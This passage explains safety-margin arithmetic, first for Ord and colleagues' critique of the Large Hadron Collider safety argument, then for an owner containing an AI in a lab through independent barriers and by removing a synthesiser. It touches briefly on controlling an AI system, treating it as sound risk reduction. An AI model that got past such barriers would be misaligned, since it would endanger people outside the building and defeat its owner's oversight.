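Ord and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to the Large Hadron Collider, where a disaster could have killed all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster through a flaw in the safety argument had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, meeting that limit required that such a flaw lead to disaster in no more than 0.15% of cases. They thought nobody had shown this, and they asked for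 further analysis, not certainty, before the collider ran. They recommended that other people repeat the calculations independently and that a separate "red team" look for reasons the argument might be wrong.

A proof and an independent argument from tests had reduced the owner's risk to about 0.05%, which is still 500 times too high if the limit is one in a million. Three more barriers, each with a one in ten chance of failing, would bring it below the limit if all their failures were independent. Barriers are most likely to come close to independence when different people design them on different principles.

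She could also lower the stakes by removing the synthesiser and letting the AI work only with materials that could not harm anyone outside the building. The worst realistic outcome might then be a ruined experiment. A 0.5% chance of that would be acceptable, so the evidence she already has would be enough.
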